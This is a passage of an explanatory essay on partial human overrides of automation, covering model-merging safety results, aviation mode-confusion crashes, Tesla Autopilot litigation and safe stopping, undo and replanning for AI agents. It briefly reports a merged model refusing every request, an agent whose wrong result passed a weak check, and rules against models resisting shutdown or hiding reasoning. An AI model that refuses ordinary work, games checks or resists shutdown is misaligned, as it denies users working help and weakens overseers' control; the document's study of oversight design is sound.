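The mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama also come close to testing a blend of two safe models, since the models at both ends of the range refused most harmful requests. Every intermediate merge answered fewer harmful requests than the starting model. Ma and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to how they scored requests for copyrighted text, so it is not good evidence that merging makes models safer, but there is also no sign that merging made these models less safe.

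Merging can still destroy a protective ability without making the model comply with harmful requests. Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, 2026) merged two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to classify how harmful a request is and the other to refuse harmful requests. With all four merging methods they tested, the merged model refused 81% to 85% of the harmful requests, but its classification accuracy was at most 12.9%. The refusal training had changed the weights more, so it dominated the merge. Losing the ability to classify requests would matter in a system that used the classification to decide which requests a person should review. The result doesn't establish the strong claim, because the version trained only to refuse may have classified requests just as badly.

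A badly damaged merged model can look safe. Qing et al. (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, tested sixteen models and found that merging them to improve alignment can produce degenerate text. *LED-Merging* (2025) describes a merged model that solved only 6.2% of a set of programming problems and appeared safe because it refused every request. A refusal rate is therefore informative only alongside a test of whether the merged model can still answer ordinary questions.

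## Mode confusion when people override automation

People who override an automated system can blend their plan with the system's without knowing it. They move one control, see the machine respond, and believe they have taken over, while the automation still uses another control to follow a different plan. The best evidence comes from aviation, because investigators can use flight recorders to reconstruct both plans almost second by second.

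### What mode confusion is

An automated system's operating mode determines what the system controls and how it responds. For example, an autopilot may hold an altitude in one mode and follow a radio beam down to the runway in another. Mode confusion occurs when someone acts as though the system were in one mode while it is in another.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods described mode confusion among airline pilots in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Cockpit automation had gained more modes and could switch between them without a pilot's command, so pilots had to work harder to keep track of what it was doing and what it would do next. A pilot who loses track may experience an automation surprise, in which the system does something the pilot did not expect.

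In 2002, the computer scientist John Rushby showed how designers could search for such surprises before an aircraft flies. He described both the automation and a pilot's simpler understanding of it as sets of states and transitions. A program then compared the two descriptions through every possible sequence of events and reported where they diverged. The results depend on how accurately the designer has guessed what pilots believe.

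According to Trautman, disagreement between an operator and automation can cause mode confusion or, at worst, an unsafe combined command. In two of the incidents below, mode confusion probably helped cause the unsafe combination.

A partial override is more likely to cause this kind of confusion than a full takeover, which does give the person full control. After a partial override, a person can believe they control the whole system when the automation still controls some of it. The part they took over responds normally, which seems to confirm the mistake.

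### Pushing against a climbing autopilot

The elevators and horizontal stabilizer on an airliner's tail raise and lower its nose. The pilot's control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged to the much larger stabilizer. The whole stabilizer can also tilt, and adjusting it to relieve the elevators is called trimming. On the Airbus A300-600, the autopilot first deflects the elevator, and the trim system moves the stabilizer after a short delay, according to the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02* (2004).

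On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying an A300-600R by hand towards Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. He pushed the wheel forward to get back to the descent path. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged the autopilots, which also went into go-around mode. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) gives the timing of what followed:

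| Seconds after the autopilots engaged | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | The stabilizer starts to tilt in the nose-up direction |
| 19 | It reaches its limit, 7 degrees from where it started, while the elevators are 8.5 degrees nose-down |
| 31 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots, but the stabilizer stays at its limit |
| 39 | An automatic stall protection raises the engine thrust, which pushes the nose up further |
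| 45 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft starts to climb |
| 53 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust |
| 68 | The nose is 53 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft has stalled |
| 87 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The first officer controlled the elevators and the autopilot controlled the stabilizer. This is divisible control, but the two used their shares for opposite purposes. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabilizer one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevators one degree. Whenever the first officer's pushing took the aircraft off the planned climb, the autopilot trimmed further nose-up to restore it, so continued pushing built up a stronger opposing command. The first officer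 apparently tried the trim switch three times, but that switch has no effect while an autopilot is engaged.

Either plan alone would probably have been safe. The weather was good, the runway was in sight, and the first officer had been flying the approach by hand without trouble. A go-around is also a routine manoeuvre. The Commission found no malfunction that contributed to the accident, and its simulation showed that the stabilizer had moved as designed. This is strong evidence for the strong claim, although it rests on a reconstruction, and the crew's later thrust changes made the situation worse.

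The crew's confusion is easier to understand from what a push on the wheel did in each mode of this aircraft:

| Operating mode | Effect of pushing the wheel |
|---|---|
| Autopilot off | The pilot controls the descent |
| Autopilot capturing the approach path | The push helps the autopilot reach the path |
| Go-around | The elevators move, and the autopilot trims the stabilizer the other way |
| Most other autopilot modes | A push of more than 15 kilograms-force disconnects the autopilot |

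A pilot who had learned what a push did in any other mode would have been wrong about what it did in go-around mode. The mode was also difficult to leave, because pressing the landing mode button did not cancel it. Selecting a new vertical mode removed the words "GO AROUND" from the display even though part of the function was still active.

The Commission could not establish what the captain believed. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, he may have thought that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode, or he may have thought he could overpower the autopilot, perhaps because of his experience on the Boeing 747. Each possibility is a form of mode confusion, but the evidence for all three is indirect.

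A similar conflict had already occurred on 11 February 1991, when an Interflug Airbus A310 was approaching Moscow and controllers ordered a go-around at 1,550 feet. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991* describes the autopilot moving the stabilizer against the captain's elevator commands. The captain thought the nose was too high and pushed forward, apparently believing that this turned the autopilot off, but the autopilot kept trimming nose-up. When the aircraft reached its selected altitude, the continued push did disconnect the autopilot, but the crew did not notice. With the stabilizer still trimmed nose-up and the engines at high power, the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and dived four times in about six minutes. The crew regained control and landed, and none of the 109 people on board was hurt.

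The two plans at Moscow were much more alike than those at Nagoya. The captain and the autopilot were both carrying out a go-around and differed only in how steeply to climb. Averaging their climb angles would have produced another reasonable climb. The danger came from dividing the controls between them. Sharing a goal therefore makes it fairly safe to average two plans, but not to split the controls.

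### Two sidesticks and one sum

On Airbus airliners since the A320, each pilot has a sidestick, and the two sticks are not mechanically connected. If both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two inputs. For inputs a and b, each between −1 (fully forward) and 1 (fully back), the aircraft responds to a + b, limited to the same range.

The sum of two commands is twice their equal blend, so opposite commands cancel in the same way. If one pilot steers fully left around a storm cell and the other steers fully right, the aircraft flies straight into it. This is the same failure as the corridor crash, and it satisfies the strong claim.

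Adding the pilots' inputs can also be unsafe when the pilots agree. Suppose that any backward input between 0.3 and 0.6 gives a safe landing, and both pilots pull back by 0.4. Their average is 0.4, which is safe, but their sum is 0.8, which may cause the tail to strike the runway. Because the set of safe inputs is convex, any weighted average of two safe inputs is safe, but their sum need not lie between them and so may be unsafe.

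The best-known accidents involving dual input are weaker evidence than these examples. AirAsia flight 8501 stalled and fell into the Java Sea in 2014, killing 162 people. Indonesian investigators found that the first officer was pulling back while the captain pushed forward. Pushing forward is the correct response to a stall, and pulling back prolongs it. The first officer's plan was unsafe by itself, so the accident supports only the weak claim.

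### One crew obeys the system and the other obeys the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two equipped aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

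An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, directed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the order, while the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

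| | Tupolev | Boeing 757 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS plan | Climbs | Descends | The aircraft move apart |
| Controller's plan | Descends | Stays level | About 1,100 feet apart at the crossing |
| What happened | Descends | Descends | Collision |

The figure for the controller's plan assumes that the Tupolev would have descended as it did. The controller's order came too late to preserve the normal margin between the aircraft, but it would still have prevented the collision. Both plans were therefore safe, but following half of each was fatal. This is probably the clearest real example of the strong claim. The opposite combination, with the Tupolev climbing and the 757 staying level, would have separated the aircraft, much as swerving and braking together did no harm in the earlier driving example.

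Each crew knew what its own aircraft was doing but not which instruction the other crew was following. Unlike the pilots at Nagoya, neither crew misread an operating mode. The controller didn't know the TCAS instructions either, because the system did not send them to the ground. German investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual, for example, treated the controller's instructions as more important and TCAS as an additional aid.

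### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car, and its cruise control limited the speed to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before trial. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, which overrode the cruise control's limit but left the automatic steering on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

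Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the car showed a visual alert that cruise control would not brake. Autopilot shut itself off and showed another visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking.

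The plaintiffs were Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo. Their lawyers called the collision a "preventable tragedy", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. They argued that the car should have responded when it detected the end of the road, however McGee was driving, and that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on such roads and monitored their attention better. Tesla had recorded Autopilot locking McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, but he often regained access by stopping and shifting into park and back into drive.

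Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding, looking away and overriding the safety features, and that no car made in 2019 could have prevented it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) added that ordinary drivers who were steering and accelerating for themselves would not expect the car to take control back, and that braking for objects outside the lane would also increase false alarms.

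In August 2025, a jury found McGee mostly responsible but assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending after supporters of Tesla filed briefs in July.

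There is some evidence of mode confusion. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle with Autopilot on. But he acknowledged that he knew it would not stop at signs and that watching the road was his job. One of the plaintiffs' experts attributed the crash to complacency and confusion, but conceded that no study or data supported the opinion that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

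The case does not establish the strong claim, because neither the driver's behavior nor Autopilot's was clearly safe on its own. A driver looking for a phone on the floor is dangerous in any car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Without the override, Autopilot would have held 45 miles per hour, but it was not designed to stop at the sign, and nobody knows whether it would have braked for the Tahoe. If it hadn't, the case would still support the weak claim, because the override made the crash worse. A car at 62 miles per hour has about 1.9 times the kinetic energy it has at 45. The verdict doesn't settle the matter either, because the plaintiffs' main complaints about the design were about where Autopilot worked, how it monitored the driver and when it braked, not about letting the driver control speed while Autopilot steered.

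### Remedies and the evidence for them

Airbus handles dual input with a priority button on each sidestick. While a pilot holds the button down, the aircraft follows only that pilot's stick instead of adding the two inputs together. If the pilot holds it for 40 seconds, the other stick stays off until someone presses a button again. Lights in the cockpit show who has control.

The button works only if the pilots agree about who should use it. French investigators found that on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, one pilot announced he was taking control and pressed the button, but the other took priority back almost at once without saying so. When the latest press takes priority, control can therefore switch rapidly between the pilots. Airlines also teach pilots to hand over control aloud, which a button can't replace.

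A warning of conflicting inputs leaves the crew to resolve them. If both sidesticks are more than 2 degrees from neutral, a recorded voice says "DUAL INPUT" every five seconds. This warning has the lowest priority of the cockpit's voice warnings, so an alert about approaching terrain can silence it when the conflict matters most.

The A300-600 originally had a warning that could have helped at Nagoya. During development, a distinctive sound played whenever the stabilizer kept moving, whether a pilot or the autopilot was moving it. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound whenever the autopilot was in command. The trim wheels and position indicators remained, but they were not always in the pilots' view, and the cockpit was dark. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that a continuous sound would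 have made the crew notice the change or suspect a fault. This judgement is plausible, but the Commission did not test it with pilots. A narrower warning that sounds only when the pilot and the trim system are working against each other would probably cause fewer false alarms.

Fully disconnecting the autopilot removes its conflict with the pilot instead of only warning the pilot about it. After an A300-600 got dangerously out of trim in 1985, Airbus developed a change that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms-force. But the change did not apply in go-around mode or in the final part of an automatic landing. Similar incidents followed at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, both after a switch to go-around mode. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that extended the rule to go-arounds above 400 feet.

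Airbus classed the modification as "recommended" rather than mandatory. China Airlines decided to install it when an aircraft's flight control computers next needed repair, and none needed repair before the accident ten months later. The Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya and kept the aircraft from getting so badly out of trim. This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because the aircraft was above 400 feet when the conflict began and the rule directly addresses the cause of the conflict. The modification still did not disconnect the autopilots below 400 feet, where a pilot has the least time to recover.

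The conflict at Überlingen was between two crews, so no switch inside either aircraft could have resolved it. The remedy was a fixed rule about authority. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. A rule that always favoured the controller would also have prevented this collision, but TCAS can react faster and coordinates both aircraft.

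A fixed rule protects people only if everyone follows it. A later version of TCAS is therefore better at recognising when one aircraft is moving against its instruction, and can respond by reversing the instruction to the other.

Always giving the person the final say is also a fixed rule, so people know which command will count, but it lets the person's mistakes through. A Tesla driver in Texas "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to National Transportation Safety Board findings reported in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman.

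### When disconnection is the surprise

The main objection to full disconnection is that it can create the confusion it is meant to prevent. A person may switch the automation off without noticing, or may suddenly have to take over a machine that is hard to control.

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were trying to fix a landing-gear light near Miami when someone apparently nudged the control column, which switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. The crew did not notice the slow descent that followed, and the crash killed 101 people. Car regulators are also concerned about accidental disconnection. Of 20 crashes that followed a recall of Tesla's Autopilot, 14 involved either a frontal collision or an inadvertent disengagement, according to a letter from the US road safety agency cited by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

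The force required to disconnect the automation is therefore a compromise. If it is too low, an accidental nudge can turn the automation off, but if it is too high, a person can struggle against the automation for a long time without disconnecting it.

At Nagoya and Moscow, the effects of the automation's earlier commands remained after it stopped giving new ones. At Nagoya, the first officer disconnected the autopilots and two seconds later told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The stabilizer was still at its limit. At Moscow, the most violent part of the flight came after the autopilot had disconnected.

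These cases favour early disconnection over no disconnection. The stabilizer at Nagoya moved 7 degrees in about 17 seconds. If the autopilots had disconnected two seconds after it started to move, the aircraft would have been less than 1 degree out of trim. A system that disconnects late should also display which control it has left in an abnormal position, with a message such as "stabilizer fully nose-up", or help return that control to normal.

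In a car like McGee's, disconnecting the automation completely at the first touch of the accelerator could be worse than a partial override. Drivers often press the accelerator briefly for ordinary reasons, and they may not have a firm grip on the wheel. If automatic steering stopped at 62 miles per hour on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that continued straight would be about 0.8 metres off its path after one second and 3 metres after two. A safer design would keep steering for a short time while sounding an alarm, and turn off only once the driver had taken the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, the car would have to stop responding to the accelerator and slow down. That would limit the driver's authority, but only after there was evidence that nobody was steering.

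## Overriding part of a software agent's plan

A software agent takes discrete actions, such as running a command, moving money or sending a message. Nobody can average "delete the file" with "keep the file", so the blends that steered robots into obstacles can't occur here. But a supervisor can still change part of the agent's plan and leave the rest in place, by blocking or editing a step or stopping the agent midway. The result may be a plan that neither the supervisor nor the agent would have chosen.

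### A migration in four steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent plans to copy the records, verify that the copy matches the original, redirect users to the new database, and delete the original. Finishing all four steps is safe, and so is never starting. In between, each step relies on the one before it:

copy → verify → redirect users → delete the original

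A supervisor sees that the agent's first command moves a large amount of personal data, and blocks it. If the agent still carries out the other steps, it will send users to an empty database and then delete the only copy of the records. The agent's full plan was safe, and so was the supervisor's plan to leave everything where it was, but combining them would destroy the data.

Verification changes no data, so the outcome depends on which of the other three steps the agent carries out:

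| Steps carried out | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Users stay on the original |
| Copy | Users stay on the original, and there is a spare copy |
| Copy, redirect | Users move to the copy, and the original remains as a backup |
| Copy, redirect, delete | The migration is complete |
| Redirect | Users find an empty database, though the original still exists |
| Copy, delete | Users lose access, and the records survive only in the copy |
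| Delete | The records are gone |
| Redirect, delete | The records are gone |

The first two outcomes are safe whether or not the agent verified the copy. The next two are safe only if it did, because an unverified copy may be missing records. That makes 6 of the 16 subsets safe.

Whoever blocks a step can avoid every unsafe subset by also blocking every step that depends on it. In this plan, that rule leaves five possible subsets, from no steps to all four, and each is safe. It excludes the sixth safe subset, verification alone, which is harmless because it only reads data. In a chain of ten steps, the rule permits 11 of the 1,024 subsets.

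The rule allows a supervisor to stop only part of a plan. If the agent's plan also includes a report on last month's storage costs, the agent can write it whatever happens to the copy, because the report doesn't depend on the migration. A supervisor can also block only the deletion, because no other step relies on it.

The verification step will catch a missing copy if the agent compares the two databases in full and stops when they differ, but many checks are weaker. For example, a check that every record in the new database matches the original will pass when the new database is empty, because there are no records to compare.

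Weak checks also let through mistakes in real work. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent in a biology laboratory that had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies but used the speed of a single fly instead. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and passed.

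### Edits and pauses

Editing a step can be harder to get right than blocking it, because the plan still looks complete. Suppose a reviewer wants to save space in the new database, so they limit the copy to the last five years of records, meaning to keep the old database as an archive. The agent had planned to delete the old database, which was safe because it was going to copy everything. After the edit, the agent copies five years of records, confirms that those records match, redirects users and deletes the old database, including all the older records.

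Replacing a step with one that does the same job can also go wrong if the two steps follow different conventions. Passi and Singh give an example from the same laboratory. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one video frame. The resulting graph can still look plausible. A reviewer who swapped a correct Python step for a correct MATLAB step could introduce the same error.

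A person can also take over a step and do it by hand. The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* described how OpenAI's Operator, an agent for online tasks, gave control to the user to enter passwords and payment details. This division of work is sensible because typing in a card number shouldn't affect the rest of the plan. But if the user also changes the concert tickets from Friday to Saturday before paying, and the agent doesn't notice, it may still book dinner for Friday.

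Many of these failures happen only if the agent follows a fixed plan. An agent that checks the current state before each action may notice that the new database is empty or that the date has changed, and capable agents often do. Scheduled jobs and groups of agents working in parallel are more likely to miss the change, because a later step may start without anyone checking the results of earlier ones.

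Even a pause, which seems the mildest override, can cause data loss in the migration if the agent resumes its plan unchanged. Suppose the agent verifies the copy at 9:00 and a supervisor pauses it until 17:00. During the day, customers place 300 orders in the old database. If the agent then resumes where it left off, it redirects users to a copy without those orders and deletes the only database that has them. The verification was correct at 9:00 but doesn't cover the later orders, so the agent has to update the copy and verify it again before continuing.

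### Transactions and sagas

Some plans have no safe stopping point between start and finish. A bank transfer, for example, takes £500 out of one account and then adds it to another. Blocking the second step satisfies the rule about dependencies, since no other step depends on it, but the £500 disappears.

Databases prevent half-finished changes with atomic transactions, in which either every change takes effect or none does. The changes stay provisional until the program commits them, which makes them all permanent together. If the program stops before that, the database discards them, so a supervisor can interrupt a bank transfer at any moment without losing money. Other users don't see the transfer until it is committed.

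A transaction works best when it is short and one system controls everything in it. An agent that kept a transaction open throughout a six-hour task could lock other people out of the same records for that whole time. The migration also involves two databases and the system that directs users to them, and an email service can't undo a message once it is sent.

For longer tasks, engineers use sagas. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into small ones and gives each a compensating operation that undoes its effects. The migration might have these:

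| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Copy the records | Delete the copy |
| Verify the copy | None needed |
| Redirect users | Carry new records back to the original, then move users back |
| Delete the original | None, unless the company kept a backup |

Overriding part of an undo carries the same risk as overriding part of any other plan, because compensations also depend on one another. They normally run in the reverse order of the steps they undo. For example, the agent must move users back to the original database before it deletes the copy. If a supervisor blocks the move but allows the deletion, users end up with no database.

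Compensation also may not restore the exact earlier state. Once users have moved, new orders exist only in the new database, so deleting it would lose them. If there is no backup, nothing can compensate for deleting the original. A designer should therefore put irreversible steps as late as possible, or make them reversible for a while. If the company locks the old database for 30 days before deleting it, a supervisor has that long to object.

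### Undo for AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers adapted these tools to AI agents. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. The system saves each operation's inputs, outputs and context so that it can identify what to reverse even if the agent that did the work is no longer available. It compensates for a single operation if that operation fails, and uses a dependency graph to run the compensations in order if the whole task fails.

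*Robust Agent Compensation* criticises this design because it relies on a language model to find the compensation and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. This objection is serious because, in the migration, the compensation for copying the database is to delete the copy, and the same command would delete the original if the model filled in the wrong name.

Writing compensations in advance reduces that risk. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires an explicit compensation for each instruction that changes an external system. A rule that permits an action under some condition then also permits the compensation if the condition stops being true. For example, if the agent may redirect users only to a complete copy, and someone later finds records missing, the system already has permission to move the users back. The paper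 also notes that compensation is hard when several agents act at once. A second agent may already be sending invoices from the new database, and moving users back would disrupt its work.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction. The task commits only if it meets its conditions and preserves certain invariants (statements that must stay true). Otherwise, the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them. A useful invariant for the migration would be "users are always connected to a complete database", which all four unsafe outcomes in the table violate. Software that checks this invariant before every step can reject the dangerous deletion, whether the plan came from the agent, the supervisor or a combination of the two. This check is the software counterpart of holding both sources to the same barrier function.

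Checkpoints restore an earlier state instead of reversing each step. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that can save an agent's environment, return to a saved version, or start a separate branch from it. The system covers both local and remote state and reports to the agent what was restored and how earlier attempts turned out. In the evaluation, agents did better work because they could explore alternatives, and users could recover from agents' mistakes with little overhead.

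Branches are useful for trying things out, but merging two safe branches can produce an unsafe result. Suppose a company has two identical backups and needs to keep at least one. In one branch, an agent deletes the first backup because the second exists, and in another, an agent deletes the second because the first exists. Each branch is safe, but a merge that applies both deletions leaves no backup. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) addresses how to check such operations exactly.

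Restoring a checkpoint can't recall a message that has already left the system. *ACRFence* (2026) identifies this as a case of the "output commit problem", a long-standing limit on restoring computers to earlier states. Restoring can also cause new harm. In experiments with the checkpoint feature of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, agents made different tool calls after a restore than before it. Duplicate detection usually relies on repeated requests being identical, so it missed these calls. An agent that paid a supplier and then went back to a checkpoint from before the payment could therefore pay twice. Keeping the record of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint, where a restore can't erase it, would at least let the agent see that it had already paid.

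Designers can also sort actions in advance by how far they can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes reversibility classes for this. Even a rough sorting helps with the migration. Verification needs no undoing, a redirect can be reversed with some work, and deletion without a backup is permanent. A supervisor who has only ten seconds should therefore use them to review the deletion.

### What rules and company codes require

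Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last four words matter most here, because they require more than an instant stop. A designer who cuts off the agent halfway through a bank transfer has stopped it but hasn't reached a safe state. The article leaves the designer to work out what counts as a safe state for a particular system. It is also harder to "reverse" an agent's completed action than a recommendation, which can be ignored. Reversing a completed redirect, for example, takes a compensating action that someone has prepared and tested.

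An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). An agent that migrates an ordinary sales database would probably not count as high-risk, so for such agents the article is a useful standard rather than a legal duty.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in draft in September 2026, bars Microsoft's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The models must also fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

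That last requirement is sound, but a designer still has to decide how a task should fail. An agent that gives up before the redirect leaves everything in order, but if it gives up halfway through, it can leave the system in disorder even though it obeyed the rule.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" that would let authorized staff pause or permanently stop a model at any point in its work. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella also wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model, and every meaningful action to leave a readable, tamper-proof record.

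Both conditions make an emergency brake more useful, because shutting down the model doesn't necessarily stop the work it has begun. If the agent has already started a database job that deletes a million records, the job will keep running after the model is off. Controls outside the model can cancel the job as well, and a reliable record shows the supervisor that it exists.

Passi and Singh are more sceptical of stop buttons, arguing that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They say effective oversight has four components: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. Intervention may mean pausing an agent, redirecting it, revising its work, rolling it back or shutting it down. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention and neglected knowledge and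 observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

In one example from Passi and Singh, five agents in a system called Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A supervisor who has paused a migration and must decide whether to let users stay on the new database can't wait that long. They recommend showing people the few cues that reveal a serious failure, rather than everything the system records, and giving overseers the time, training and authority to act on them.

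### Stopping at once and stopping safely

An immediate stop and a safe stop can conflict, and the better choice depends on the step in progress.

Suppose the agent redirects 10,000 users at 500 a second, which takes 20 seconds. If a supervisor stops it after 10 seconds, half the users are writing to the old database and half to the new one. Neither database is complete, and the longer this lasts, the harder they are to reconcile. Letting the agent finish, or moving the first 5,000 users back, takes another 10 seconds and puts all the users on the same database.

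Now suppose the agent is deleting the original at 1,000 records a second when the supervisor realises that the copy is incomplete. A half-finished deletion is much better than a finished one, so the agent should stop immediately.

A single stop button can handle both cases if the designer decides in advance what each step should do when someone presses it. The deletion stops at once, the redirect finishes or reverses, and the copy can stop partway, because an incomplete copy harms nobody as long as users stay on the original. These choices may depend on why the person pressed the button. If the new database is leaking customers' data, finishing the redirect would expose more people, so the system should move users back to the original.

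The delay before a safe halt is at most the length of the longest step that can't stop partway, plus any time needed to reverse it. A commitment period has the same drawback, and designers can reduce it by shortening those steps. For example, if the company redirects all users at once by changing one setting, instead of moving them in batches, there is no 20-second period.

When a supervisor tells an agent to stop, a separate program should wind down the work by following instructions written beforehand. The agent shouldn't finish anything itself, because the supervisor may have stopped it for malfunctioning or being under an attacker's control, and in that case its judgement about how to finish safely is worthless. The separate program acts as a backup controller, so it needs full control over the step it is finishing, and the agent should lose its access immediately.

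The separate program can also fail, for example by waiting forever for a service that has stopped responding. A safe stop therefore needs a time limit, after which the system cuts off all access and alerts a person to the unfinished step. The display should also distinguish "stopping" from "stopped", because a supervisor who confuses the two (a mild form of mode confusion) may start repairs while the program is still making changes.

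### From a freeze to a new plan

A supervisor who wants to change part of a plan can do so more safely in this order:

1. **Freeze new actions.** Software outside the agent withdraws its permission to start anything. The freeze must also cover scheduled jobs and any other agents working on the same task. Steps already in progress stop, finish or reverse as the designer decided.

2. **Report what is done, in progress and pending.** The report should draw on the databases and services themselves, because the agent's own account may be out of date. Some results will be unknown. If the agent sent a payment request and the freeze came before the reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. The report should list it as unknown, because listing it as failed invites a second payment. It should also show which completed steps people can still undo, and for how long.

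3. **Turn the override into a constraint on the whole plan.** "Don't run this copy command" covers one step. "Customer data must stay in Europe" covers every step, including ones the agent hasn't thought of yet.

4. **Finish, undo or replan from the present state.** Finishing makes sense if the remaining steps already satisfy the constraint, and undoing makes sense if the task no longer has a point. In other cases the agent makes a new plan that starts from what the report shows and keeps the constraint fixed.

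5. **Check the new plan before lifting the freeze.** Every step should have what it depends on, and the plan should preserve the invariants at every point, including while it is undoing earlier work.

Suppose the agent redirects users at 9:05. At 9:20 a supervisor learns that the new database is outside Europe and freezes the task. The report shows that the agent has copied and verified the records and redirected the users, but the deletion is still pending. Customers have placed 40 orders since 9:05.

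Blocking only the deletion would keep the original safe but leave customer data in the wrong place. Finishing the migration would also leave the data in the wrong place, and would delete the original. Restoring the 9:00 checkpoint would put users back on the original but lose the 40 orders. With the constraint in place, the agent can instead pause new orders briefly, copy the 40 orders back to the original, verify them, move the users back and delete the copy abroad. Then it can plan a new migration to a database in Europe.

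Replanning requires an agent to handle a situation that its original plan didn't anticipate. *SecondChance* (2026) is a benchmark for a closely related skill, recovering from an error. It restores the environment and the history the agent could see to the moment just after a mistake, and checks that details such as database values match before the agent continues. A simulated user then responds to the agent's new actions instead of repeating replies from the earlier run. An agent that recovers well from mistakes should also be better at continuing after an override, but the two skills aren't identical, because an override may require the agent to accept a restriction on a plan that was working rather than repair a mistake.

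### Why not always stop everything?

A supervisor could avoid dangerous partial overrides by always cancelling the whole task, but this would often waste work. Suppose the copy took six hours and the supervisor objects only to deleting the original. Blocking the deletion is safe and keeps the six hours of work, and the company can delete the original later if everything goes well.

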